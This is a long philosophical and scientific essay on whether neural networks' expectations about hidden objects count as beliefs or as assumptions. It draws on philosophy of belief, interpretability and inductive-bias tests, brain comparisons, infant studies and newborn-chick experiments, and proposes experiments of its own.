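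The way we ordinarily talk about people's beliefs supports Dennett's view. Someone who has watched a ball go into a box believes that it hasn't turned into a teapot, although she has probably never had that thought. People have countless such beliefs, and it is hard to imagine that each has its own state in the brain. So the lack of an explicit state for "objects persist" can't by itself show that a network doesn't believe it.

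Defenders of the requirement can reply that she would agree about the teapot as soon as someone asked, and could then reason from it. Nobody can ask a video predictor, and although a language model can answer, its answer might come from texts about object permanence and be unconnected to the processing that places the apple in Box B. How a system can use the information therefore seems to matter more than whether it stores the information as a statement.

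### States that other reasoning cannot use

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stich argues that psychology should distinguish beliefs from other states that help cause them. He calls these states subdoxastic, or below the level of belief. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated, which means they combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. Subdoxastic states have neither feature.

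The usual example is grammar. Suppose a speaker's language system contains a rule, but she doesn't know that it does. She has read, and believes, that if this rule holds, a certain linguist is wrong. The rule and this belief together imply that the linguist is wrong, but she doesn't draw the conclusion, because the rule is available only for producing and understanding sentences.

Inferential integration can be tested in a video model, although nobody knows how to test one for access to consciousness. For example, if the ball is in the box, then the box is not empty, the ball is not on the table, and it will probably roll out if the box tips over. A state that affected all these predictions would be fairly well integrated. A state that affected only the codes for the inside of an opened box would resemble the speaker's rule.

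Some of the predictors that Xie and Alanwar trained kept a ball in their output when it was behind a mask, but not when it was in a closed box. The evidence so far therefore suggests narrow states, and "objects persist" may be the wrong description of what these predictors learned. "Things behind this kind of mask stay there" fits their output better, and a network could learn several such assumptions that are unconnected.

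However, Stich's distinction fits a bare video predictor badly. He introduced subdoxastic states as causes of beliefs, and a predictor may have no beliefs for its states to cause. It also has no general capacity for reasoning from which a state could be cut off. A fairer test would be a robot that plans with the predictor, or a language model that has to answer many kinds of question about the same apple.

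It is also unclear whether belief requires so much integration. The Brains Blog's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later discussion with the same title, describes someone who can consciously judge that a principle of grammar is true. She also believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but she isn't disposed to infer that he is. It would be natural to say that she believes the principle but has failed to connect it with her other belief.

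*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* makes a broader objection, which concerns cases where people's words conflict with their other behaviour. Intellectualists identify the belief with the state behind the words, because they consider it more sophisticated. The paper replies that this state and the one behind the other behaviour are equally good candidates for belief, since both are imperfectly integrated and imperfectly sensitive to evidence. If that is right, a network's state for the ball doesn't need perfect integration either. But a state that affects only one kind of prediction would still be a poor candidate, since even people's habits usually affect more than that.

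### Whether a belief must be open to revision

Grace Helton argues that a state which cannot be revised is not a belief. Her two main premises are that a person rationally ought to revise a belief when she has relevant evidence against it, and that if she rationally ought to revise a state, she must be able to do so with her current psychological mechanisms and skills. A state she cannot revise in this way must therefore be something else, such as a supposition.

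This condition applies to the expectation about a particular ball as well as to the general principle. The predictor trained on boxes barely revised its expectation after an empty view, which counts against calling that expectation a belief. But Helton requires only the ability to revise, which the predictor may still have despite one failure to respond to ambiguous evidence.

The general principle depends largely on what counts as the network's own ability. While the weights are fixed, the network can't revise anything encoded only in them. It could perhaps adapt within a clip if several balls vanished from several boxes, because its activations reflect what it has seen so far. Engineers can also change the weights by training the network on scenes where objects vanish. When they choose the data and start the process, this seems closer to brain surgery than to a change of mind. But learning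 changes connections in a brain too, so the answer might differ for a robot that kept adjusting its weights as it acted.

An obvious objection to Helton is that people revise their beliefs badly. Stephens (2014) notes in *Framing the web* that, in many empirical studies, people's belief revision falls far short of the usual norm of coherence, and that influential accounts in cognitive science identify hard computational limits on revising a whole system of beliefs at once. Helton can accept much of this, because a person can revise one belief in response to relevant evidence without checking all the others. The principle that objects persist is a harder case for Helton. Adults who watch a magician make a ball vanish look for the trick, and newborn chicks seem to go on expecting objects to persist even after contrary experience. People and animals may not believe this principle in Helton's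 sense either.

Still, refusing to give up the principle after one magic trick is reasonable, and does not show that it is beyond revision. Suppose that a learner gives odds of a million to one that balls persist, and that each unexplained disappearance is ten times as likely if they don't. If the disappearances are independent, the odds after six of them are

10⁶ × (1/10)⁶ = 1

so the learner now considers both possibilities equally likely. A learner that gave persistence a probability of exactly 1 would never change its mind, however many balls vanished. After a single disappearance, the two would be almost impossible to tell apart, because the first would still give odds of 100,000 to one. Experimenters therefore need to present a lot of counter-evidence before they conclude that a network's expectation is fixed.

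### Rules for balls and rules for anything

We can also describe what a network has learned by how widely its rules apply. Shea calls a computational step content-specific if it leads to true or probable conclusions only because of the particular things represented. A network that classifies pictures may have learned to go from certain shapes to "train" and from others to "cherry", and the rule for trains doesn't help it recognise cherries. By contrast, the inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" is not content-specific, because its form works just as well for meerkats.

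A network could learn content-specific steps, such as predicting a red ball when a red ball has gone into the box and, separately, a blue cup when a blue cup has gone in. It could instead learn to copy the code of whatever goes in, keep it with the box, and use it when the box opens. That procedure would work for an object that had never appeared in training. Xie and Alanwar varied the look of the boxes and backgrounds during training, but the object was always a ball, so it would be worth testing their predictor on other objects.

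Shea also discusses an argument by the psychologists Gallistel and King that bears on long hiding times. A system that deals with the past only through dispositions to respond to whole sequences of inputs needs a response for every possible sequence. With three possible events at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. A system that records where the ball is and updates the record can use the same procedure at each step. This is a reason to expect a network that could follow a ball through any series of swaps to have something like a record of its location. But Shea points out that transformers manage more with learned dispositions than Gallistel and King supposed, so success over a few swaps would be only weak evidence of such a record.

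Language models show signs of both kinds of processing. Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs work across unrelated subjects, while CodeLlama's remove tag is tied to a particular word. Shea also mentions evidence that some components of language transformers perform relatively general operations, such as linking different mentions of the same thing.

This distinction is not a test for belief. Shea thinks that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation. A person may infer "Fido barks" from "Fido is a dog" without using the premise that dogs bark, and both thoughts can be beliefs. Similarly, a general procedure for copying objects could work without any state that represents the persistence of objects. Every reasoner has to follow some rules without stating them, since applying a stated rule requires a further rule. Human object permanence might be such a rule, in which case calling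 it an assumption in a network wouldn't distinguish the network from us.

### Measuring what a network assumes

If no state in a network represents an assumption, a probe can't detect it, but the assumption should still affect how the network learns. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) base a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a model on one task, fine-tune copies of it on many small new tasks, and check how each copy extends its few examples to new cases. A few examples never determine the right answer for every other case, so the copies' answers show the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to extend examples in some ways and not in others.

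For a world with a limited number of states and tasks with two possible answers, the test uses two quantities:

respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | same state)

distinguishing state = P(*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) | different states)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two inputs, and *m* gives a fine-tuned copy's answers to them. The probabilities are averages over many small tasks. A model that gave the same answer to every input would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states.

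In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

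Then they fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet. Given 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and three didn't include the distance between planet and sun. The search found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that received the true physical state, so the task was feasible. The formulas only summarise the model's predictions and are probably not what it computes, but they show that it did not apply the same law of gravity across samples.

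Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such models do extend by testing a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. It scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing states, with both scores rescaled so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was worse at distinguishing boards that allowed the same next moves (0.46) than boards that allowed different ones (0.63), so it seems to have grouped boards partly by which moves could come next.

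A closed box looks the same whether or not the ball is inside, so a video model with the same tendency would group full and empty boxes together when it learned a new task. Even if its internal activity preserved the difference, as in Shai and colleagues' small transformers, the model might not use that difference when generalizing from new examples.

The Othello results also show the method's limits. The trained transformer learned to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so it had gained something useful about the board from its training that the two scores did not reflect. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When the number of examples rose from 10 to 500, the score for respecting state fell from 0.86 to 0.58, and the score for distinguishing states rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge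 that researchers have to specify the world model they are testing for.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of the planetary result in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues' model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with initially unrelated codes, and training put these codes only roughly in order. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer continuous coordinates and added some noise during training. When the transformer received only the last two positions, linear probes could read the gravitational force from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it received 100 positions, the probes read the force less accurately (about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit (about 0.998). The transformer also made better predictions with the longer history.

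A model that doesn't extend Newton's law may therefore rely on another regularity, such as Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Failing a test for one world model doesn't prove that a network has none. But Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so their results don't show that the model would use its representation of force in a new task. Their remedy would also work badly for object permanence, because the last two frames before a box opens show only the closed box. A network limited to those frames would have no evidence of the ball unless it carried a state forward from earlier ones.

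A similar test for object persistence could use two identical boxes and one ball. The experimenter would fine-tune a video model to answer 1 if the ball is in the left box and 0 if it is in the right, using only a few clips in which the boxes don't move. In the test clips, the boxes swap places after they close.

| Ball goes into | Boxes afterwards | Answer if the model follows the ball | Answer if it goes by the last view |
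|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | Stay | 1 | 1 |
| Right box | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left box | Swap | 0 | 1 |
| Right box | Swap | 1 | 0 |

The fine-tuning clips fit both rules, so the model's answers after a swap would show which rule it tends to extend. The experimenter would repeat the test with many objects, containers and arbitrary labels. Testing a network with random connections would show how much of the result came from the network's design. The experimenter would also test a network trained on scenes where objects jump around, to see whether experience of lasting objects mattered. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor would need separate tests because their outputs differ so much in what they indicate about closed boxes.

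### Tests that separate belief from assumption

The swap test would measure a tendency to treat objects as lasting, which a network could have with or without beliefs. To find out whether the network also has something like a belief about this ball, experimenters need to know how its expectation about the ball changes and what else that expectation affects.

One test is whether the network revises its prediction when it sees counter-evidence. After the ball goes into the box, the clip could show it leaving through a hole in the back, and the network should then predict an empty box. In a control clip, a second ball would leave a different box, and the network should still predict a ball in the first one. The way the ball leaves must be new to the network. Xie and Alanwar's network succeeded with real hands, but its training included clips in which coins were removed, so it may have learned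 only what follows each familiar kind of clip.

Another test is whether the model uses the same state in unrelated tasks. An experimenter could find the state that makes the model predict a ball when the box is opened, change that state while the box is shut, and then tip the box over or ask how many objects are in the scene. If the state works like a belief, these other predictions should change too. If only the prediction for the opened box changes, the state is closer to Stich's subdoxastic states. To avoid the problem with newly trained probes, the experimenter should use outputs the model already has, or fine-tune the model very little.

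The last test is whether the network's expectation about one hidden object can change without changing its expectations about all of them. If two boxes each hold a ball, an intervention that removes the first ball from the network's expectations should leave the second in place. If both disappear, the experimenter has probably altered something the network uses for every hidden ball. CodeLlama fails a version of this test when it loses track of both pills after one leaves its box.

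An experimenter could run the same test through learning, by fine-tuning the model on a few clips of a blue box with a false bottom, through which every ball falls unseen. A person would soon stop expecting balls in the blue box but would still expect them in red ones. If the model did the same, it could revise what it expects of one box while still relying on objects to persist elsewhere. If it stopped expecting balls in any box, the fine-tuning would have changed the general assumption, and the model would have had no separate expectation about the blue box to revise.

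## Where comparisons with infants and brains fail

The test with the blue box uses a person's reaction as its standard. Much of the research on hidden objects in networks does the same with adults, infants or monkeys. This is reasonable because people are the clearest example of a system that follows hidden objects, and psychologists have spent decades learning how to test for this ability in subjects who can't describe what they expect.

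Peters and Kriegeskorte argued in a 2021 review that engineers should use psychologists' tasks as benchmarks, and that psychologists should use networks to work out theories they had left vague. Adults can follow three or four moving targets among identical distractors, and up to eight if the objects move slowly. They do about as well when the targets pass completely behind something. They can usually report where a hidden target was and how it was moving, but often not its colour or shape. They also seem to extrapolate its path from its velocity without allowing for acceleration. The recognition networks of the time could not track objects in this way, because they analysed each picture separately.

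That programme is sound, but researchers have also drawn conclusions about networks from their similarities to brains or infants, and several of these conclusions don't follow.

### A hidden ball in the frontal cortex

The most direct comparison between networks and brains on hidden objects uses Mental-Pong, a video game for monkeys. A ball crosses the screen and disappears behind a rectangle, and the monkey has to move a paddle to intercept it. Earlier recordings suggested that neurons in the dorsomedial frontal cortex track the ball while it is hidden. In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*, Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues tested how well different networks predict the activity of 1,889 units recorded from two monkeys.

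Most of the networks combined an encoder, already trained on pictures or video, with a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself. The encoder turned each frame into a code, and the recurrent network learned to predict the next code from the earlier ones. It was trained on simulated scenes of objects falling, rolling and colliding, not on the game. For each of 79 starting positions, the researchers gave the network the visible part of the ball's path, which lasted about 1.2 seconds, then let it run without input for the roughly 0.9 seconds when the ball was hidden. They fitted a weighted sum of the network's activity to each neuron's activity on some of the data and tested the fit on the rest.

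| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the neurons |
|---|---|
| Two video encoders (VC-1 and R3M) with a recurrent network | 46–49% |
| The same encoders, last visible frame only | 19–25% |
| Encoders trained on still pictures, with a recurrent network | At most 30% |
| Networks that predict pixels | 14–25% |
| Networks with a fixed number of object slots | 14–23% |
| True position of the hidden ball | 51% |
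| True position and velocity of the hidden ball | 61% |

The networks that predicted the neurons best also tended to carry the most accurate information about the ball's position and velocity (R = 0.70). Nayebi and colleagues conclude that mental simulation in monkeys and people is most consistent with predicting the future in a space of codes useful for many tasks. Neither scale alone nor slots helped. The training target evidently matters, since a third video encoder, VIP, scored at most 18% despite having the same design as R3M and learning from some of the same video.

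The last two rows of the table limit what this comparison shows about mechanism. Four numbers, two for the ball's position and two for its velocity, predict the neurons' activity better than any of the networks do. These numbers come from the game's own program and involve no neural mechanism. A network can therefore get a good score by carrying the same information as the neurons, however it computes that information. The recordings are good evidence that the monkey's brain follows the hidden ball. The scores suggest that some networks can also follow it for about a second, but they don't show that the networks do it the same way the monkey does.

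Which networks ranked as most like primates also depended on the comparison. When Nayebi and colleagues asked whether two objects in a simulated scene would touch, people were right 74% of the time. The best networks were right 61% to 63% of the time, and they were the pixel predictors that had done badly on the monkey data. One of them predicted that the ball in Mental-Pong would stay still. Across all the networks, accuracy on the touching task was unrelated to how well they encoded the hidden ball's position and velocity.

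### What a good fit can hide

Fitting network activity to neurons has a more general weakness. A network whose activity varies in many independent directions gives the fitting procedure more material from which to build each neuron's response. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, measure this with the effective dimensionality:

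*D* = (Σ λᵣ)² / Σ λᵣ²

Here λᵣ is the variance of the activity along direction *r*. If the activity varies equally in ten directions, *D* is 10. If it varies in three, with variances of 8, 1 and 1, then *D* is 100/66, or about 1.5. In one set of models of the mouse brain, the score for predicting neurons rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of *D*. Other groups found the same relation for vision in monkeys and hearing in people.

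The scores for the hidden ball might have the same problem. That problem is unlikely to explain all of the difference between networks, because recurrent networks attached to large image encoders still did badly. But comparing networks with the same effective dimensionality would be more convincing.

Other measures of likeness have their own faults. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum cite research in which Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, failed to distinguish networks with feedback connections from networks without them. Another measure accounts for the order of processing stages in the brain. Among 29 networks compared on that measure, those that were better at classifying pictures were less like human vision. Poldrack thinks that brains and networks both have genuine representations, but points out that there is no single correct space for comparing their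 patterns of activity.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies input to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal reaches any of several places arranged in a triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, and found units with similar lattices. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks trained this way develop hexagonal grid cells if their units cannot have negative activity. This resemblance doesn't establish that brains have grid cells because they solve the same task, though it can seem more persuasive than a similar test score.

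Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to check this. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres across. Few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one to be counted as having them.

Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They appeared when each output unit had to respond most strongly near one place and be suppressed in a ring around it, but not when the ring was left out or when the target was a pair of coordinates. The width of the target response determined the grid spacing. Each network also developed only one spacing, while an animal has several, each about 1.4 times the next smaller one.

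Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, dispute the claim that grids are so fragile, and say that the critics' simulations have to be read in the context of the published theory. This is a fair point as far as it goes, because networks that don't meet a theory's conditions for grids can't refute it. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply varied the width of the target only between 11 and 13 centimetres. When they varied it between 8 and 20 centimetres, using networks of the same size, they again found the grids highly sensitive to it.

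Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the researchers who proposed the theory obtained grid-like units in a shallow network that received no information about movement and only had to reproduce the same targets. Since these units can arise without the task, and thousands of networks performed the task without developing them, finding them in a network is weak evidence that it solves the same problem as the brain in the same way.

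Similar responses to hidden objects also wouldn't show that a video model and a brain share a mechanism. A unit in the model that stays active while a ball is behind a screen would resemble the neurons recorded in Mental-Pong, much as V-JEPA 2's code for direction already resembles the one in the monkey's visual cortex. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would have to interfere with both systems in corresponding ways and find that they fail in the same way.

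### Where the memory is

Neurons that track a hidden ball fit a common picture of short-term memory, in which cells keep firing for as long as the memory lasts. Language models seem to do the opposite, since their lookbacks retrieve a fact from the earlier text only when the model needs it. One might conclude that brains keep objects in memory while transformers only look them up.

That contrast is too simple, because Peters and Kriegeskorte describe evidence for a second kind of storage in the brain, called activity-silent storage. Brief changes in the strength of connections may store the information, so it need not appear in the neurons' firing. A later signal that passes through the altered connections restores the activity. Peters and Kriegeskorte also report that silent and active storage seem to interact, depending on the task.

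A toy model shows how close this can come to looking something up. Suppose that each box has its own pattern of activity *k*, each object has a pattern *v*, and perceiving an object in a box strengthens the connections between the two patterns by *vk*ᵀ. With the apple in Box A and the key in Box B, the connections contain

*M* = *v*_apple *k*_Aᵀ + *v*_key *k*_Bᵀ

Nothing has to fire in the meantime. When the pattern for Box B returns as a cue, the connections produce

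*Mk*_B = *v*_apple (*k*_A · *k*_B) + *v*_key (*k*_B · *k*_B)

If the patterns for the two boxes don't overlap, the first term is zero and only the pattern for the key remains. Attention in a transformer also weights stored contents by how well their labels match a cue, but it stores each item separately.

Changes of this kind in the brain fade, while a transformer's codes for earlier words stay unchanged for as long as the text remains in its input. People also don't keep a complete copy of what they have seen. But these differences concern what the system stores and for how long. If a probe found no trace of the apple in a person's neural firing during a silent interval, nobody would conclude that she had stopped thinking of the apple as a lasting thing. The lack of a running record in CodeLlama's activity doesn't by itself justify that conclusion about CodeLlama either.

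### Object files and binding labels

Psychologists' evidence for object files comes largely from indirect effects on perception. In one standard experiment, a letter appears briefly in each of two shapes. The letters vanish, the shapes move, and a letter appears in one of them. People identify this letter faster if it appeared in the same shape before. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that the benefit also occurs when the first item is a picture of an apple and the second is the word "apple". It doesn't occur between associated words such as "bread" and "butter", so the file seems to record what kind of thing the object is.

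The marker for an individual object can also persist when the description of its features changes or is lost. People can keep following an object whose colour changes, and infants sometimes forget an object's features but keep the marker for it. Adults sometimes assign one object's features to another, especially when the two pass close together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that an object file has separate parts for the individual and its properties, somewhat like the subject and predicates of a sentence. They see this as support for the language of thought, the hypothesis that much thinking uses sentence-like mental representations.

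The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models are similar in one important respect, because the code for a country kept its meaning when the researchers gave it another country's label. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count this independence as a feature of a language of thought, and accept that neural networks might implement such a language.

The likeness may end there. An object file follows an object through space. If the object goes behind a screen, the file keeps referring to it only if it comes out at a suitable place and time. Binding IDs have no known counterpart to this. It is also unknown whether a binding ID could survive the loss of everything the model has read about an object, as an infant's pointer can. Comparing unprompted errors would be most informative. If a model confused the contents of two boxes under the same conditions in which people confuse two objects,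 this would be better evidence of a likeness than a swap imposed by an experimenter.

Even if a network's representations exactly matched human object files, that would not settle whether the network has beliefs. According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, object files come from perceptual processes that are largely insulated from the rest of a person's thinking. A person's object files can therefore differ from her beliefs. Someone watching a cartoon, for example, can follow a drawn ball behind a drawn wall without believing that there is a ball or a wall.

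### Looking times and prediction errors

Garrido and colleagues call V-JEPA's prediction error "surprise", which invites a comparison with infants who look longer at an impossible event. The two measures share an experimental design, but they differ in other ways. The network doesn't learn from the error during the test and can't choose what to watch next. Looking is the infant's own behavior, and it also depends on interest, tiredness and how familiar the scene is.

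The direction of the effect is also less certain in infants. A higher error always means the network predicted the frames less well, but infants may look longer at an event because it is unexpected or because it is familiar. In the 1985 experiment, the impossible event was also the familiar one, so sceptics can argue that some infants were still interested in the screen's full swing, and that the result can be explained without assuming they represented the hidden box. They can also cite Piaget's finding that young infants don't search for hidden objects, which Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) call highly replicable in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*.

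Defenders of the richer interpretation reply that the control group had no overall preference for the full swing. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on looking, so a preference for watching familiar movements can't explain it. Wood and colleagues cite simplified reaching tasks, including one in which five-month-olds reached in the dark for an object at its remembered position.

Failures in looking experiments are just as hard to interpret. In a study that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues discuss, a duck came out from behind a screen and went back, and then a ball did the same. Twelve-month-olds expected two objects behind the screen, but ten-month-olds didn't. When later researchers first demonstrated what each object was for, such as drawing with a marker, even four-month-olds looked longer when only one object was there. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures reflected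 limits on performance. A sceptic could object that an ability that appears only after such preparation is fairly fragile.

The reaching experiments make it likely that young infants retain something about a hidden object. It is less certain that this amounts to the understanding Baillargeon and colleagues described in 1985. Either way, the answer doesn't apply to V-JEPA, because a network could get the same pattern of scores from a regularity about the edges of screens even if infants do understand that hidden things persist, and its error might come from a state that represents the ball even if the infants' looking has a simpler explanation.

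### Chicks raised in an unnatural world

Newborn chicks, unlike young infants, can walk to a hidden object. They also have a reason to, because they become attached to the first moving thing they see and try to stay near it. Wood and colleagues hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with video displays. For the first four days, the only object each chick saw was a red shape that moved around a virtual room, and nothing ever passed in front of it.

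In the tests that followed, two virtual screens rose from the floor and the shape went behind one of them. Cameras recorded which screen the chick stayed near for the next two minutes. In a harder version, one screen slid across to cover the shape and then carried it back to the side, much like the moving box in the test that V-JEPA 2's predictor failed. The chicks spent more time at the correct screen in both the easier version (t(7) = 6.52, p = 0.0003) and the harder one (t(7) = 4.10, p = 0.005). During the first minute, all eight chicks reliably chose the correct screen in the easier version, and seven did in the harder one. The preference was weak in the second minute.

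The second experiment used eight new chicks. Four grew up in a natural world, where the shape went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens came down. For the other four, the shape always turned up behind the opposite screen, as if it had jumped there unseen. These chicks saw this happen thousands of times and never saw the normal outcome. In the tests, the screens stayed up. The chicks from the unnatural world still went to the screen that the shape had gone behind (t(3) = 4.01, p = 0.03), as did those from the natural world (t(3) = 4.58, p = 0.02). The groups were small, but the chicks averaged well over a thousand trials each, and every one showed the effect in the first minute.

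Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence in chicks develops before hatching and resists opposing evidence. They suggest that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina, which move along continuous paths, train the visual system inside the egg, and that the result may then become fixed. They don't claim that experience is irrelevant, and in earlier research, chicks raised with an object that jumped about in plain view had impaired object permanence.

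The neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes offers a different explanation in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a blog post that he describes as quick and poorly researched. He accepts the results but suspects that they come from an innate brainstem mechanism that doesn't learn. It might keep a map of the surroundings that marks where something worth approaching is likely to be. If part of the scene moves, the marks move with it. Such a mechanism would send a chick to the screen where the shape disappeared, and it could also follow a screen that carried the shape away. On this account, the mechanism evolved to suit a world of lasting objects, so the assumption that objects last is built in and the chick doesn't have to learn it.

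The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and an even simpler one is possible for the chicks in the unnatural world. Wood and colleagues tested them only on the version in which the shape itself moved behind a screen, so they could have succeeded by going to where they last saw it. The unnatural world also contradicted only part of object permanence. The shape always came back, so those chicks had evidence that it moved in impossible ways, but not that it ceased to exist. A chick that learned to go to the opposite screen would still have treated the shape as lasting.

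None of this shows where a network's ability has to come from. Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA to argue that an understanding of objects need not be innate, but V-JEPA is at most evidence that it can be learned from video, not that animals learn it that way. The chicks are evidence that one species can have the ability without any experience of hidden objects after hatching, but that is no reason to think that engineers have to build the principle into a network. If Wood and colleagues are right about the retinal waves, the chicks' ability itself comes from a kind of training.

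### What resistance to evidence means

If the chicks can't give up their expectation, it isn't a belief on Grace Helton's view. But her condition may be too strict, since a chick that hurries to the right screen seems to be a good example of an animal acting on a belief.

Both conclusions could be right, because they concern different expectations. The chick goes to whichever side the shape went, so its expectation about the shape's current location depends on evidence. Its general tendency to expect the shape where the visible path led persisted through thousands of contrary events. The expectation about location could therefore be a belief while the general principle remains an assumption, as it might in a network.

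The results also don't show that the chicks couldn't revise anything. Wood and colleagues measured where the chicks stood, not what they expected to see when the screens came down. A chick might have learned that the shape would reappear on the other side while an older mechanism still controlled where it walked. If a person did this, we would probably say they were acting out of habit even though their belief had changed.

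This affects how we should judge the predictor that Xie and Alanwar trained on boxes, which kept predicting a ball after its hiding place reappeared empty. It would be unfair to deny that the network has any belief-like state merely because its general expectation is hard to change, since an animal's may be just as rigid. But the predictor failed to update its expectation about a particular ball, and the chick experiments didn't test that. An experimenter could do so by lowering the correct screen to reveal an empty space and seeing whether the chicks look elsewhere.

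### Comparisons that remain useful

Experimental design is the best thing to borrow from research on infants and animals. With the right controls, matched pairs of possible and impossible events are as informative about a network as about an infant, even if the network resembles an infant in no other way.

Specific errors are also more useful than overall scores. If people ignore acceleration when they predict where a hidden object is, they should expect a ball that speeds up behind a screen to reappear later than it does. An experimenter can check whether a network also predicts that the ball will reappear too late. A shared error would suggest a similar shortcut, which an intervention on the network could test. Brain recordings from animals can also suggest what to look for in a network, such as a state that encodes both position and velocity while the ball is hidden.

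Researchers can also control a network's training far more completely than a chick's early experience. They could train one video model from scratch in the natural world of the second chick experiment and an identical one in the unnatural world. The shape's return is equally predictable in both, so a network without a built-in preference should learn to expect it behind the opposite screen in the unnatural world. If that network still predicted the shape behind the screen where it disappeared, the expectation would have to come from the network's design. Xie and Alanwar's training on randomly jumping objects can't show whether it does, because their predictor had already learned from ordinary video.
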